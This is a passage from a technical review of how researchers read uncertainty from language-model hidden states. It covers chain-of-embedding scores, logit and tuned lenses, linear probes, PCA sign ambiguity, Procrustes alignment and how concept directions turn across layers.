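| Direct path | (4/4)/3 = 0.33 | (53/53)/3 = 0.33 | 0 |
| Winding path | (12/4)/3 = 1 | (83/53)/3 = 0.52 | 0.48 |

The winding path gets the higher score, which is supposed to mean that its answer is more likely to be right. Wang and colleagues found that correct answers took longer relative paths, with smaller angles, and they compare this to slow, deliberate thinking in people.

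The second score, CoE-C, treats each step as an arrow with length M and angle A, averages the arrows and takes the length of the result. When the angles are small, this is close to the average step length. For the winding path, CoE-C is 3.91 and the average step length is 4. The published formula does not divide by the distance from start to end, so CoE-C also grows with the length of the vectors.

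Wang and colleagues tested seven models on questions in four areas. In mathematics, CoE-C had an average AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for output entropy, the best of ten other label-free methods. In the other three areas, the better of CoE-C and CoE-R reached 0.64 to 0.67, while the best alternative reached 0.55 to 0.59. CoE-R did worse than guessing on mathematics in Qwen1.5-7B, where it scored 0.38.

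Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, associate confidence with steadiness instead. For each generated token, they compute the cosine similarity s between every layer's hidden state and the last layer's. They smooth this curve and find the layer τ where it bends most sharply, ignoring roughly the first ten layers. Two scores follow:

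- **Stability** is 1 minus the variance of s up to layer τ.
- **Convergence** is the average rise in s per layer from τ to the last layer.

The token's score is the average of the two. The paper calls this score "uncertainty", although higher values mean more confidence. The score for a whole answer is the sum of its token scores, each weighted by how much attention the token receives from one attention head.

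The convergence score contains less about the path than its definition suggests. Adding up the rises from layer to layer cancels everything in between, and the last layer's similarity with itself is 1. What remains is

convergence = (1 − s_τ) / (L − τ)

Suppose a model has 32 layers, the bend is at layer 22 and the similarity there is 0.8. The score is 0.2/10 = 0.02, whether the similarity then climbs steadily or first drops to 0.3. A token that has reached 0.95 by layer 22 scores only 0.005, even though Bu and colleagues describe early settling as a sign of confidence.

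The combined score nevertheless did well against methods based on the output. With Llama 8B, its AUROC was 0.84 on factual questions. On school mathematics it was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the strongest competing method the paper cites. The lead was sometimes tiny, as with Qwen 7B on conversational questions (0.767 against 0.760). Bu and colleagues did not compare the method with a probe on hidden states.

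These studies give conflicting accounts of what an uncertain path looks like. *D2HScore* (2025) reports, as Wang and colleagues did, that invented answers go with weaker movement between layers. In Eusebi and colleagues' summary questions, by contrast, efficient paths went with correct answers. The methods follow different paths: an average over a written answer, the full hidden state of each generated token, and the MLP updates at a single token. A long or winding path has no fixed meaning across these methods. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) uses relative angles and distances much like those in CoE-R, but keeps a separate value for each pair of layers and trains a small neural network on these values to flag factual errors, so it doesn't have to assume in advance which direction indicates an error.

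### The path as a sequence of answers

Another way to follow a path is to work out what the model would answer if it stopped at each layer. The logit lens does this by skipping the remaining layers and applying the model's final step, which turns a hidden state into word probabilities, directly to that layer's hidden state.

In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens on GPT-2 XL as it completed 330 English idioms. At each of the 48 layers they computed −log p, where p is the probability of the model's final output word. Correct and incorrect completions had visibly different curves, and the researchers concluded that the speed of convergence reflects uncertainty.

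The headline AUROC of 0.92 comes from the last layer alone, so it doesn't test speed. At that layer, −log p ranks the answers exactly as the highest output probability does. It averaged 0.43 for correct completions and 1.91 for incorrect ones, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.15. Many of the prompts also contained only one word of the idiom, which gave the model little context.

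The logit lens can mislead because layers arrange their information differently. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that it gave implausible predictions in several models, and they proposed a correction in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A_l h + b_l)

The matrix A_l and the vector b_l convert a hidden state from layer l into the form the final step takes as input. The researchers keep the model unchanged and fit one pair for each layer, so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible.

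In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) applied the tuned lens to five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets. They kept only the scores of the answer letters, converted them to probabilities at each layer, and averaged the probability curves separately for right and wrong answers. They treated wrong answers as uncertain, so even a confident mistake counted as uncertain.

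In each model, the average probability of the eventual answer jumped at about the same layers whether or not that answer was right, although it ended lower for wrong answers. The layer at which the model settled on its answer was also distributed similarly for right and wrong answers. Kim and colleagues conclude that models reach their answers in largely the same way when they are uncertain, and that simple methods may not be enough to detect the uncertainty.

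Their correlations soften this conclusion. For each model and dataset, they correlated whether the answer was wrong with the layer at which it settled. They report in the text that 80 per cent of these correlations are below 0.3, but in the paper's table it is 58 of 85, or 68 per cent. All but four are positive, and the largest is 0.48. Models therefore tend to settle later on wrong answers, but the difference is usually too small to be much use for a single question. In two of the five models, this delay was significantly larger on datasets where the model was more accurate.

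Answer curves can align even when the paths are informative, because the lens discards most of the movement. The four probabilities of a four-option question depend only on the differences between four scores. At any one layer, three directions determine these differences (apart from a rescaling step), so a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates can move along thousands of other directions without changing the relative scores. If the answer in the example depended only on the first coordinate, the winding path would appear as 0, 3, 1, 4, and the lens would not show its climb from 3 to 7 in the second coordinate. Fitting the lens to the final output also does nothing to preserve information that the output doesn't use. And averaging over questions can hide detours that happen at different layers in different questions.

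A vocabulary readout can still detect some differences between paths. Belrose and colleagues used tuned-lens trajectories to detect prompt injections (inputs that try to override a model's instructions), often with near-perfect accuracy. The movement that the lens misses may also have little to do with uncertainty, since it can include any information about the question that doesn't affect the answer letter.

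### Path features against raw hidden states

Results from these papers are hard to compare because the papers use different questions, labels and probes. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) held these constant in *From Signals to Transfer*. They trained the same kind of linear probe on 19 inputs, using five models and seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether the model's answer was right. The first column averages over all five models, and the other two are for Qwen3-8B alone.

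| Input to the probe | Same dataset | New dataset, same type of question | Different type of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states averaged over layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Last-layer hidden state | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Hidden states of all layers, kept separate | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Internal Variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Highest output probability | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| CoE-R | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
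| CoE-C | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

On familiar data, raw hidden states perform best by a wide margin. The best input is the average of the hidden states over all layers, which discards the order of the layers. Keeping the layers separate preserves the path but scores slightly lower, perhaps because the probe must then fit many more weights from about 800 examples.

The chain-of-embedding scores are close to chance. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, also found that CoE-C did much worse than the group's own method on trivia questions, at 0.65 against 0.89. Wang and colleagues got their better results from answers with written reasoning, whereas Srey and colleagues asked for only the final answer in their main comparison, so the scores may need long answers to work.

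Srey and colleagues also included a version of the answer-by-layer path, using the logit lens to get the ten highest word probabilities at every layer. These probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.76 on familiar data, while those from the last layer alone gave 0.75. The small difference fits Kim and colleagues' finding that the path to an answer, expressed as probabilities, adds little to the final probabilities.

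On a different type of question, the ranking changes. Raw hidden states fall to between 0.60 and 0.64, while Internal Variance hardly drops. It consists of three numbers: output entropy and two measures of how widely the hidden states are spread across layers. One of the two is circular variance:

1 − | average of h_l / |h_l| over all layers |

One measure is 0 when the hidden states of all layers point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions and cancel out. The other is based on the determinant of a covariance matrix between layers, which is larger when the layers vary more independently of one another.

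So structured features can help when the data changes, but neither of these measures depends on the order of the layers. Shuffling the layers would change path length, turning angles and reversals, but not Internal Variance. The success of Internal Variance suggests that comparing layers is useful, but gives little evidence about whether the path through them matters.

The advantage may also be fragile. When Srey and colleagues used a single spread measure, probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders. On Gemma-3-12B, compressed features again held up better than raw hidden states, but the ranking of the individual features changed substantially. The comparison does not include Eusebi and colleagues' eleven features, which contain far more detail about the path through the layers than the two chain-of-embedding scores. In Eusebi and colleagues'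 preliminary tests on datasets left out of training, those features beat the highest output probability in only some cases.

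## Whether a flip between layer plots is in the model or in the method

The residual stream has the same coordinates at every layer, so researchers can measure a path through it directly. A PCA plot replaces those coordinates with new axes, and because Sridhar and colleagues ran PCA separately at each layer, the axes differ from plot to plot. When the certain and uncertain clusters changed sides between plots, either the hidden states or the axes could have reversed.

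### Why a principal component has no fixed sign

A principal component v satisfies Cv = λv, where C is the covariance matrix. Multiplying both sides by −1 gives C(−v) = λ(−v), so −v is an eigenvector too. It has the same length as v, and the variance along it is the same:

(−v)ᵀC(−v) = vᵀCv = λ

PCA finds the direction of greatest variance, but the variance along any direction v is the same as along −v. A prompt that scores 4 on v scores −4 on −v, so replacing v with −v mirrors the plot. A plot of two components has four equally correct versions because each axis can point either way. Reversing both axes rotates the plot by 180 degrees.

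Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, explain where a component's sign comes from. Software usually computes PCA with a singular value decomposition, which writes the centred data as a sum of terms uσvᵀ. In each term, v is a component, σ measures how much the data vary along it, and u lists the examples' scores, rescaled to length 1. Since (−u)σ(−v)ᵀ = uσvᵀ, the data can't determine the sign. It depends on the program's numerical steps, and Bro and colleagues regard it as practically random. Two standard MATLAB routines gave opposite signs for three of the four components of the same small matrix.

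Slightly different data can also flip a component's sign. Bro and colleagues repeatedly drew 200 random images from a set of 265 photographs of ten people and ran the decomposition on each draw. Each component can be displayed as a blurry face, and in some runs the second component, and occasionally the third, came out as a photographic negative.

### How scikit-learn chooses a sign

Sridhar and colleagues used scikit-learn, a Python library that applies a fixed sign rule, so running the same data twice gives the same plot. The rule changed in May 2024. According to scikit-learn's release notes, *Version 1.5* (2024), PCA now sets the sign from the component's own values instead of from the scores (the transformed data).

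Debian's *extmath.py*, a copy of a scikit-learn source file, contains the code for both rules. Under the earlier rule, the example with the largest absolute score always gets a positive score. Under the current rule, the loading with the largest absolute value is always positive, where loadings are the numbers that make up the component. watex's *Source code for sklearn.decomposition._pca*, a copy of the newer PCA code, applies the current rule after every method of computing the components.

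Neither rule makes the signs agree between layers. Suppose the certain prompts average (2, −2) and the uncertain prompts average (−2, 2) at two neighbouring layers, so the clusters don't move. At the first layer the leading component is (0.719, −0.695), and its largest loading is already positive. The certain average scores 2 × 0.719 + 2 × 0.695 = 2.83, and the uncertain average scores −2.83.

At the next layer, a small change in the spread of the prompts turns the axis by two degrees, to (0.695, −0.719). The loading with the largest absolute value is now −0.719, so the current rule reverses the component to (−0.695, 0.719). The certain average now scores −2.83 and the uncertain average 2.83. The clusters swap sides on the plot even though neither average has moved.

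The earlier rule can fail in the same way, and one prompt among the 6,228 in *Mapping Clinical Doubt* could be enough to mirror an entire plot. If the most extreme scores at one layer are 6.1 in the certain cluster and −6.0 in the uncertain cluster, the rule puts the certain cluster on the positive side. If they are 6.0 and −6.1 at the next layer, the rule reverses the axis.

A component of real hidden states has hundreds or thousands of loadings, so the two largest can easily be close in size. The current rule would cause fewer accidental flips in a model where one coordinate dominates the component across layers, at least until another coordinate overtook it.

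Bro and colleagues propose a more meaningful rule, which points each component the way most of the data point. They square each score, give the square the score's original sign, add up the results, and reverse the component if the total is negative. This works well for data such as light spectra, whose values are nearly all positive, but does little for two balanced clusters in centred data. In the example, the certain prompts add about as much to the total as the uncertain ones subtract, so the total is near zero and its sign depends on chance. Bro and colleagues mention that centring can make their rule arbitrary.

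### When components swap or mix

The order of the components can also change. PCA orders them by variance, so a direction with variance 4.1 comes before one with variance 4.0. If those variances become 4.0 and 4.1 in the next layer, the two directions swap axes in the plot. Clusters that were side by side then appear one above the other, although the data has barely changed.

Components with similar variances can also mix. Suppose two coordinates are uncorrelated at one layer and have a covariance of 0.1 at the next. The table shows how far this rotates the leading component.

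| Variances of the two coordinates | Gap | Turn of the leading component | Largest turn the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4 | 4 | 1.4° | 2.9° |
| 4.1 and 4.0 | 0.1 | 31.7° | Any |

The last column comes from the Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970, which limits how far an eigenvector can turn when its matrix changes. In the version by Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, the bound for a single component is

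sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / gap

θ is the angle between the old component and the new one, and E is the change in the covariance matrix. ‖E‖ is the greatest length E can give a vector of length 1, which is 0.1 in both rows. The gap is the distance from the component's original variance to the nearest variance of any other component. With a gap of 4, sin θ is at most 0.05. With a gap of 0.1, the upper bound is 2, which doesn't restrict the angle because a sine never exceeds 1. The original theorem requires a gap between the eigenvalues of the old matrix and those of the new one. The 2014 version is easier to apply because it requires only the old matrix's gap.

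*Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) likens the gap to signal strength and the change to noise. The Davis-Kahan bound can be too pessimistic when the gap is moderate. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) derives a tighter bound for changes unrelated to the structure of the original matrix. A transformer layer computes its update from the hidden states, so its changes may not meet that condition.

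A large gap can protect a component from mixing with others, but the component can still come out reversed. The bound applies to the angle between two lines, and v and −v lie on the same line, so the bound doesn't determine the sign.

The gap can vary greatly between layers of the same model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the variance shares for Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 layers, using 65,705 hidden states from 88 articles.

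| Vectors | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Layer 0 | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Layer 4 | 93.3% | 0.7% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 8.0% |
| Layer 11 (the last) | 64.0% | 1.9% |
| After the final normalisation | 6.0% | 2.2% |

At the embedding, the first two components explain nearly equal shares of the variance, so a slightly different set of articles could swap or mix them. At layer 4, the first component explains far more than any other. In three untrained copies of the model, the first component never explained more than about 5 per cent at any layer, so the large gap comes from training. The gap between the second and third components also matters for a two-dimensional plot. If it is small, the vertical axis can change from layer to layer while the horizontal axis stays the same.

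*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports something similar in LLaMA2-7B-Chat. It compares the leading components of neighbouring layers by canonical correlation, which measures how closely weighted sums of one set of scores can match weighted sums of the other. Reversing, reordering or mixing the components within a set doesn't affect the result. The correlation for the first component alone stayed close to 1 across the layers. The average for the top three components dropped sharply at layers 4 and 12, but these drops disappeared when the top ten were included.

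One explanation for this pattern is that directions moved into or out of the top three at those layers but stayed within the top ten. A plot of the second and third components could then look reorganised even though only the ranking had changed. The near-perfect correlation for the first component doesn't rule out mirrored plots, because the canonical correlation between a component and the same component with its sign flipped is also 1.

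### What the reported inversion can establish

Reversing one axis would make the clusters change places, as they did in the two Qwen models, and reversing both would swap them along both axes. Sridhar and colleagues' paper describes no step to make the axes' signs agree between layers, so the plots alone can't establish that the model reorganised anything.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the first two components reportedly change orientation at the last layer. Sridhar and colleagues describe a similar shift in Qwen1.5 between layers 13 and 23. A small gap in variance between two components could explain both changes. The variances of the first three components at each layer would show whether the gaps were small enough.

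The layers where the flip appears also give some reason to suspect that it comes from the method. For Qwen2.5, the paper names layers 17 and 23 but not the layers between them. If the clusters returned to their original sides in between, a real inversion would mean that the model reversed the arrangement, restored it and reversed it again within seven layers. An arbitrary sign in the method could produce the same pattern without the model reversing anything.

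A real swap also requires large updates. If the mean difference between certain and uncertain prompts is (2, 0) at one layer and (−3, 0) at a later one, the layers in between must have added (−5, 0), a vector as long as the two differences combined. This is possible, and anyone with the hidden states can check it by subtracting the earlier mean difference from the later one.

The arrangement may still have changed, because an arbitrary sign can hide a real reversal as easily as it can produce a false one. If the clusters in the worked example had actually traded places at the second layer, the reversed axis would have put each back on its original side, and the two plots would have looked alike.

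### Tests that separate the two explanations

The next table extends the worked example to both possibilities. The clusters stay where they were in the middle column and really swap in the last column. The leading component is the same in both, because swapping two equal groups doesn't change the covariance matrix.

| At the second layer | Clusters stay | Clusters swap |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the certain prompts | (2, −2) | (−2, 2) |
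| Component under scikit-learn's current rule | (−0.695, 0.719) | (−0.695, 0.719) |
| Score of the certain average (2.83 at the first layer) | −2.83 | 2.83 |
| Component after orienting it by the labels | (0.695, −0.719) | (−0.695, 0.719) |
| Its cosine similarity with the first layer's component | 0.999 | −0.999 |
| Score of the certain average on the first layer's component | 2.83 | −2.83 |

**Orienting by the labels** means reversing any component on which the certain prompts have a lower average score than the uncertain ones. This puts the certain cluster on the positive side in every plot, so the plots can no longer show a flip of either kind, and the components must be compared directly. A cosine similarity near 1 between two layers' oriented components means that the distinction points the same way in both, and a value near −1 means that it has reversed. Orientation is unreliable when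 the two groups have nearly the same average score, because the component then has little to do with certainty.

**A shared basis** prevents the problem. The researcher fits PCA once and projects the hidden states of every layer onto the same components, as in the last row of the table. The scikit-learn documentation for *TruncatedSVD*, a related method, recommends fitting once and keeping the fitted object. Ning and colleagues built this option into their plotting tool to compare experimental conditions in one frame with the same axis limits.

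Researchers should subtract each layer's own average before the projection, because a shift shared by all the prompts could otherwise move both clusters across the plot. Components fitted on layer 10 can't show a distinction that first appears along a new direction at layer 17, so the clusters would seem to merge. Fitting on all layers together avoids this, but layers whose hidden states are far apart will dominate the result unless the researcher rescales them.

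**A probe carried across layers** has its sign fixed by the training labels. A principal component's sign is arbitrary, but reversing a logistic probe's weights would turn its correct predictions into mistakes. A probe trained at layer 10 can therefore be tested at layer 17. An AUROC well above 0.5 means the distinction has kept its direction, at least in part. A value near 0.5 means the probe's direction no longer separates the groups, and a value well below 0.5 means their order has reversed.

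Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, used this test on word order. They borrowed it from neuroscientists, who train a classifier on brain activity at one moment and test it at another. In a Greek relative clause, the subject can come before the verb, which is the usual (canonical) order, or after it, with the same meaning. The researchers ran 128 sentences with such clauses through a Greek version of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on layers 20 to 31 to tell the two orders apart and tested it on the earlier layers. Its AUROC was significantly below 0.5 across a run of early layers, and the same happened with 1,024 sentences and in two related models.

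Zacharopoulos and colleagues emphasise that, in those early layers, the probe classified 99.3 per cent of the sentences with unusual order as canonical. This is weaker evidence of a reversal than the AUROC, because the probe also classified 98.0 per cent of the canonical sentences as canonical. An overall shift in the probe's inputs between early and late layers could make it give nearly every sentence the same label without any reversal. A shift that affects all the sentences equally can't push the AUROC below 0.5.

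Their probe also used only the mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided a distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy-tailed it is) of the hidden states, rather than the full hidden states. The weights on these statistics changed sign around layer 22, which could happen without any direction in the residual stream reversing. For example, the weight on variance would change sign if high variance went with unusual word order in early layers and with usual order in late ones. The weights are also less reliable in the final layers, because the two orders became hard to tell apart there. The method would work well on Sridhar and colleagues' prompts if the probe used the full hidden states.

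Resampling shows how much a plot depends on the particular prompts. The researcher repeatedly draws a new set of prompts from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and runs PCA on each set. Bro and colleagues resampled 61 light spectra 100 times. The leading components kept changing sign until the researchers applied their sign rule, which made the curves directly comparable. For the certainty prompts, each draw should keep both members of a pair together, along with all other pairs based on the same claim.

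If layer 17's clusters change sides from one draw to the next, the sign in the published plot is arbitrary. A stable sign can be arbitrary too. Suppose the component is (0.8, −0.6) at one layer and (0.6, −0.8) at the next, a turn of 16 degrees. Scikit-learn's current rule makes the loading with the largest absolute value positive. That loading is clear in both layers, so the rule would reverse the second component in nearly every draw. Resampling is more useful after orienting the components, when the remaining spread in their angles shows how much they mix.

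Another option is to choose a statistic that the sign can't affect. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (2026) takes determinants of small blocks of the decomposition, one for each selected group of tokens, and measures the entropy of their signs. Reversing a component changes the sign of every determinant. For example, seven positive and three negative signs become three positive and seven negative, and the entropy is 0.88 bits either way. Such a statistic can't show a false reversal, but it would also miss a real one of that kind.

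### What Procrustes alignment would erase

Procrustes alignment is a common way to make plots comparable. It turns or mirrors one set of points to fit another as closely as possible. If aᵢ is prompt i at one layer and bᵢ is the same prompt at another, the method finds the matrix R that minimises

Σ |aᵢ − Rbᵢ|², subject to RᵀR = I

The condition RᵀR = I restricts R to rotations and reflections, which leave all distances between points unchanged. Aligning two PCA plots with R undoes reversed axes, swapped axes and mixing between the two plotted components. Any remaining difference is a change in shape, such as clusters that have moved apart or split.

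Procrustes alignment would also erase the inversion if it were real. Suppose the certain average moves from (2, −2) to (−2, 2) and the uncertain average moves the opposite way. Multiplying every point by −1 puts both averages back where they started, so the aligned plots show no change. Forbidding reflections doesn't help, because in two dimensions multiplying by −1 is the same as rotating by 180 degrees.

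It is safer to fit R on other text, such as neutral sentences with no "must" or "might", and then apply it to the certainty prompts. R would then correct for a general rotation between layers without hiding a reversal that affected only the certain and uncertain prompts. This requires the full hidden states, or one basis per layer for both kinds of text. But the residual stream already provides common coordinates, so researchers can usually check whether a direction has reversed without the alignment.

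### A first component that measured vector length

A component may have little to do with the distinction of interest even after its sign is settled. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) studied how Gemma 3 4B, an instruction-tuned model with 34 layers, represents contradictions and paradoxes. For each of 17 philosophical cases, Lee wrote an original statement, three rewordings and a coherent control, for a total of 85 statements. One original describes a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and its control describes a square drawn inside a circle.

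The model had to classify each statement as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined (raising a real question without contradicting itself). It gave the expected label for 47 of the 85 statements, and it labelled 58 of the 85 paradoxical. Lee recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer.

Separate PCA plots for four layers looked very different, but none showed four distinct clusters. At layer 12, the first component accounted for 92.2 per cent of the variance, and its scores correlated at 0.99995 with the lengths of the hidden states. The horizontal axis of that plot therefore showed almost only vector length. When Lee rescaled every hidden state to length 1 and repeated the analysis, the first component's share fell to 26.1 per cent.

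Four invented hidden states show how this can happen.

| Statement | Hidden state | After rescaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | (100, 1) | (1.000, 0.010) |
| Incoherent | (110, −1) | (1.000, −0.009) |
| Incoherent | (120, −1) | (1.000, −0.008) |
| Coherent | (130, 1) | (1.000, 0.008) |

All four vectors point in nearly the same direction and differ mainly in length. The first coordinate has a variance of 125 and the second a variance of 1, so the first component accounts for 99 per cent of the variance. Its AUROC for coherence, however, is 0.5, which is no better than chance. After rescaling, the first coordinate hardly varies, and the leading component separates the two groups.

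Linear probes found a difference between coherent statements and the others that Lee's plots did not show. Lee trained one probe at each depth to tell the two groups apart and tested it on cases it had not seen. Lee measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups. Only 17 of the 85 statements were coherent, so always answering "not coherent" would be right 80 per cent of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

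| Input to the classifier | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.50 |
| Hidden state, layer 12 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state, layer 18 | 0.79 |
| Hidden state, final layer | 0.76 |
| Number of tokens | 0.54 |
| Words and word pairs | 0.49 |
| Short strings of characters | 0.52 |

At layer 12, where the plot mostly showed vector length, the probe already did better than the classifiers based on the text alone. Lee tested the peak at layer 18 by shuffling the labels within each case 1,999 times, which gave a p-value of 0.0005, or 0.0175 after correcting for the 35 depths tested. This correction doesn't adjust the peak score of 0.79, which is the best of 35 results from a small dataset, so a new set of statements would probably give a somewhat lower score.

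The probe may also detect something other than coherence. Lee wrote every coherent statement as a control for an incoherent one, so any habit in how Lee wrote the controls would help the probe. The poor results from word and character counts make an obvious habit unlikely. Lee treats the plots as descriptions and bases the claim about coherence on the probes.

### The same ambiguity in contrast-consistent search

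Leaving PCA out of the analysis doesn't always remove the sign problem. Contrast-consistent search, described earlier, also finds a direction without labels. Its loss for a statement is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the "Yes" and "No" versions. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, give the statement's truth score after training as ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻). Exchanging p⁺ and p⁻ leaves both terms of the loss unchanged but turns a truth score of s into 1 − s.

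For the statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia", a probe that outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No" gives a truth score of 0.9. Reversing the signs of the probe's weights and offset turns every output p into 1 − p, so the outputs become 0.1 and 0.9. The truth score falls to 0.1, but the loss is still 0.01, so the training objective doesn't determine whether a high score means true or false.

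The tie is exact only when p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1, which the first term of the loss encourages. With outputs of 0.9 and 0.3, the loss is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. The reversed probe outputs 0.1 and 0.7 and has a loss of 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The training procedure would then select the reversed probe, although its lower loss is unrelated to which statements are true.

Sadiekh and colleagues trained such probes at every layer of 16 models, using matched pairs of harmful and safe statements. They propose two new measures of whether a model treats the members of a pair as opposites. One of them, the Contradiction Index, is

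p⁺q⁺ + p⁻q⁻

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the outputs for the safe statement and q⁺ and q⁻ those for the harmful one. It is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The other, Polar Consistency, compares the output for accepting one statement with the output for rejecting the other. The paper illustrates the measures with invented outputs.

| Scenario | Safe, "Yes" | Safe, "No" | Harmful, "Yes" | Harmful, "No" | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
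|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model favours the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Model favours the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |

Reversing the probe in the top row gives 0.08, 0.92, 0.89 and 0.11, which is almost the bottom row. Sadiekh and colleagues describe the two rows as opposite beliefs, but without an independent way to fix the probe's sign, the outputs can't show whether a model favours harmful statements or the probe is reversed. The two measures are nearly the same in both rows, so they can indicate whether the model separates the statements but not which one it favours.

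A few labelled statements are enough to determine a probe's sign. If a probe classifies 80 per cent of statements correctly with one sign, a majority vote over five independent labelled examples will pick that sign 94 per cent of the time. Each layer needs this check because its probe is trained separately and can end up with either sign. Without it, a chart of truth scores by layer can make the model's assessment of a statement appear to flip between layers 16 and 17 when only the probe's sign has flipped.

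## Whether the direction itself turns from layer to layer

A mean difference has a fixed sign because the labels determine which average to subtract from the other, whereas the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. So if the mean difference between certain and uncertain statements points in different directions at layers 10 and 17, the hidden states have changed. Measurements on many models show that such directions turn a great deal between layers. It is harder to tell whether any of them reverse, and whether the certainty direction turns by itself or along with everything else in the hidden state.

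### What a layer has to add

Let d(l) be the average hidden state of the certain statements entering layer l, minus that of the uncertain ones. A layer adds its output to every hidden state, so the mean difference changes in the same way:

d(l+1) = d(l) + a(l)

Here a(l) is the layer's average output for certain statements minus its average output for uncertain ones. Anything the layer adds equally to both groups cancels out. The direction turns unless a(l) lies along the same line as d(l). The table shows what different additions do to a mean difference of (2, 0).

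| Layer adds | New mean difference | Cosine with the old one | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (4, 0) | 1 | Grows |
| (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | Shrinks |
| (0, 2) | (2, 2) | 0.71 | Turns by 45° |
| (0, 10) | (2, 10) | 0.20 | Turns by 79° |
| (−3, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 | Reverses |

The direction fully reverses only if the added vector points opposite to the existing difference and is longer than it. Adding a vector at a right angle, however long, can bring the cosine between the old and new directions close to 0 but never below it.

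The earlier signal can remain even when the cosine is low. After the layer adds (0, 10), the groups still differ by 2 along the first coordinate. A probe that uses only this coordinate works as well as before, provided the spread along it hasn't changed.

A reversal can also happen gradually. If the mean difference goes from (2, 0) through (2, 2), (0, 2) and (−2, 2) to (−2, 0), each direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the next, but the first and last are opposites. Comparing only neighbouring layers would miss the reversal. The turning angles described earlier don't measure it either, because they follow a single example rather than the difference between two groups.

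### Turning in 29 models

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) measures how far mean differences turn across layers in 29 base models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. It covers 17 concepts, including certainty, defined as "degree of confidence or assertion strength". This is worded certainty, as in the sentence pairs with "must" and "might". The figures below come from the paper's second version, which withdraws several claims from the first.

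Each concept has about 250 pairs of passages on the same topic, one that expresses the concept and one that doesn't. Language models from five companies wrote the passages, and Henry kept a pair only if all the models that contributed to it agreed on its label. When people later checked a sample, they found problems with the pairs for three concepts, but certainty was not one of them.

At every layer, Henry computed the mean difference at the last token and a separation score, which is the length of the mean difference divided by the typical spread within the groups. This score rises and falls with depth, and Henry divided each network into segments at the low points between peaks. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) describes this method in more detail. The average was 2.21 segments per concept per model. The main measure, the entry-exit cosine, compares the direction at the start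 of a segment with the direction at its end.

The entry-exit cosine averaged 0.285, or an angle of about 73 degrees, and was below 0.5 in 91.5 per cent of the 493 combinations of model and concept. The direction for certainty turned more than the average concept's. In the base versions of two models that Sridhar and colleagues studied, the cosine averaged over all concepts was 0.216 (Llama-3.2-1B) and 0.403 (Qwen2.5-0.5B).

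Some of this apparent turning could be sampling noise, because a different set of passages would give a slightly different mean difference. To estimate the noise, Henry split the pairs in half and computed a direction from each half at the same layer. In seven models, the two directions had an average cosine of 0.970, far above 0.285.

That comparison isn't quite fair, because Henry measured the noise at the layer with the highest separation score, and directions are harder to estimate at the start of a segment, where the groups are less distinct. By a rough calculation that treats the noise at the two layers as independent, noise alone would produce a cosine of 0.285 only if the directions from the two halves had a cosine of about 0.04 at the start of the segment. A cosine that low is unlikely deep in a network. But the segments cover every layer, so 493 of the 1,091 start at the first layer,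 where the last token's hidden state may contain little information about the passage. Henry acknowledges the mismatch and points out that the stored data are enough to measure the noise at the right layers.

Noise also varies between models. In Gemma-2-2B, the two halves had a cosine of only 0.760. Henry describes how the agreement grows with the number of pairs by

cos(n) = 1 / (1 + c/n)

where n is the number of pairs in each half and c is about 49 for Gemma-2-2B and 3.3 for GPT-2. With 125 pairs in each half, the formula gives 0.72 and 0.97. Reaching 0.95 would take about 930 pairs per half for Gemma and 63 for GPT-2. Without a check of this kind, a researcher could mistake Gemma's noisier directions for faster turning.

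### Segment length and late settling

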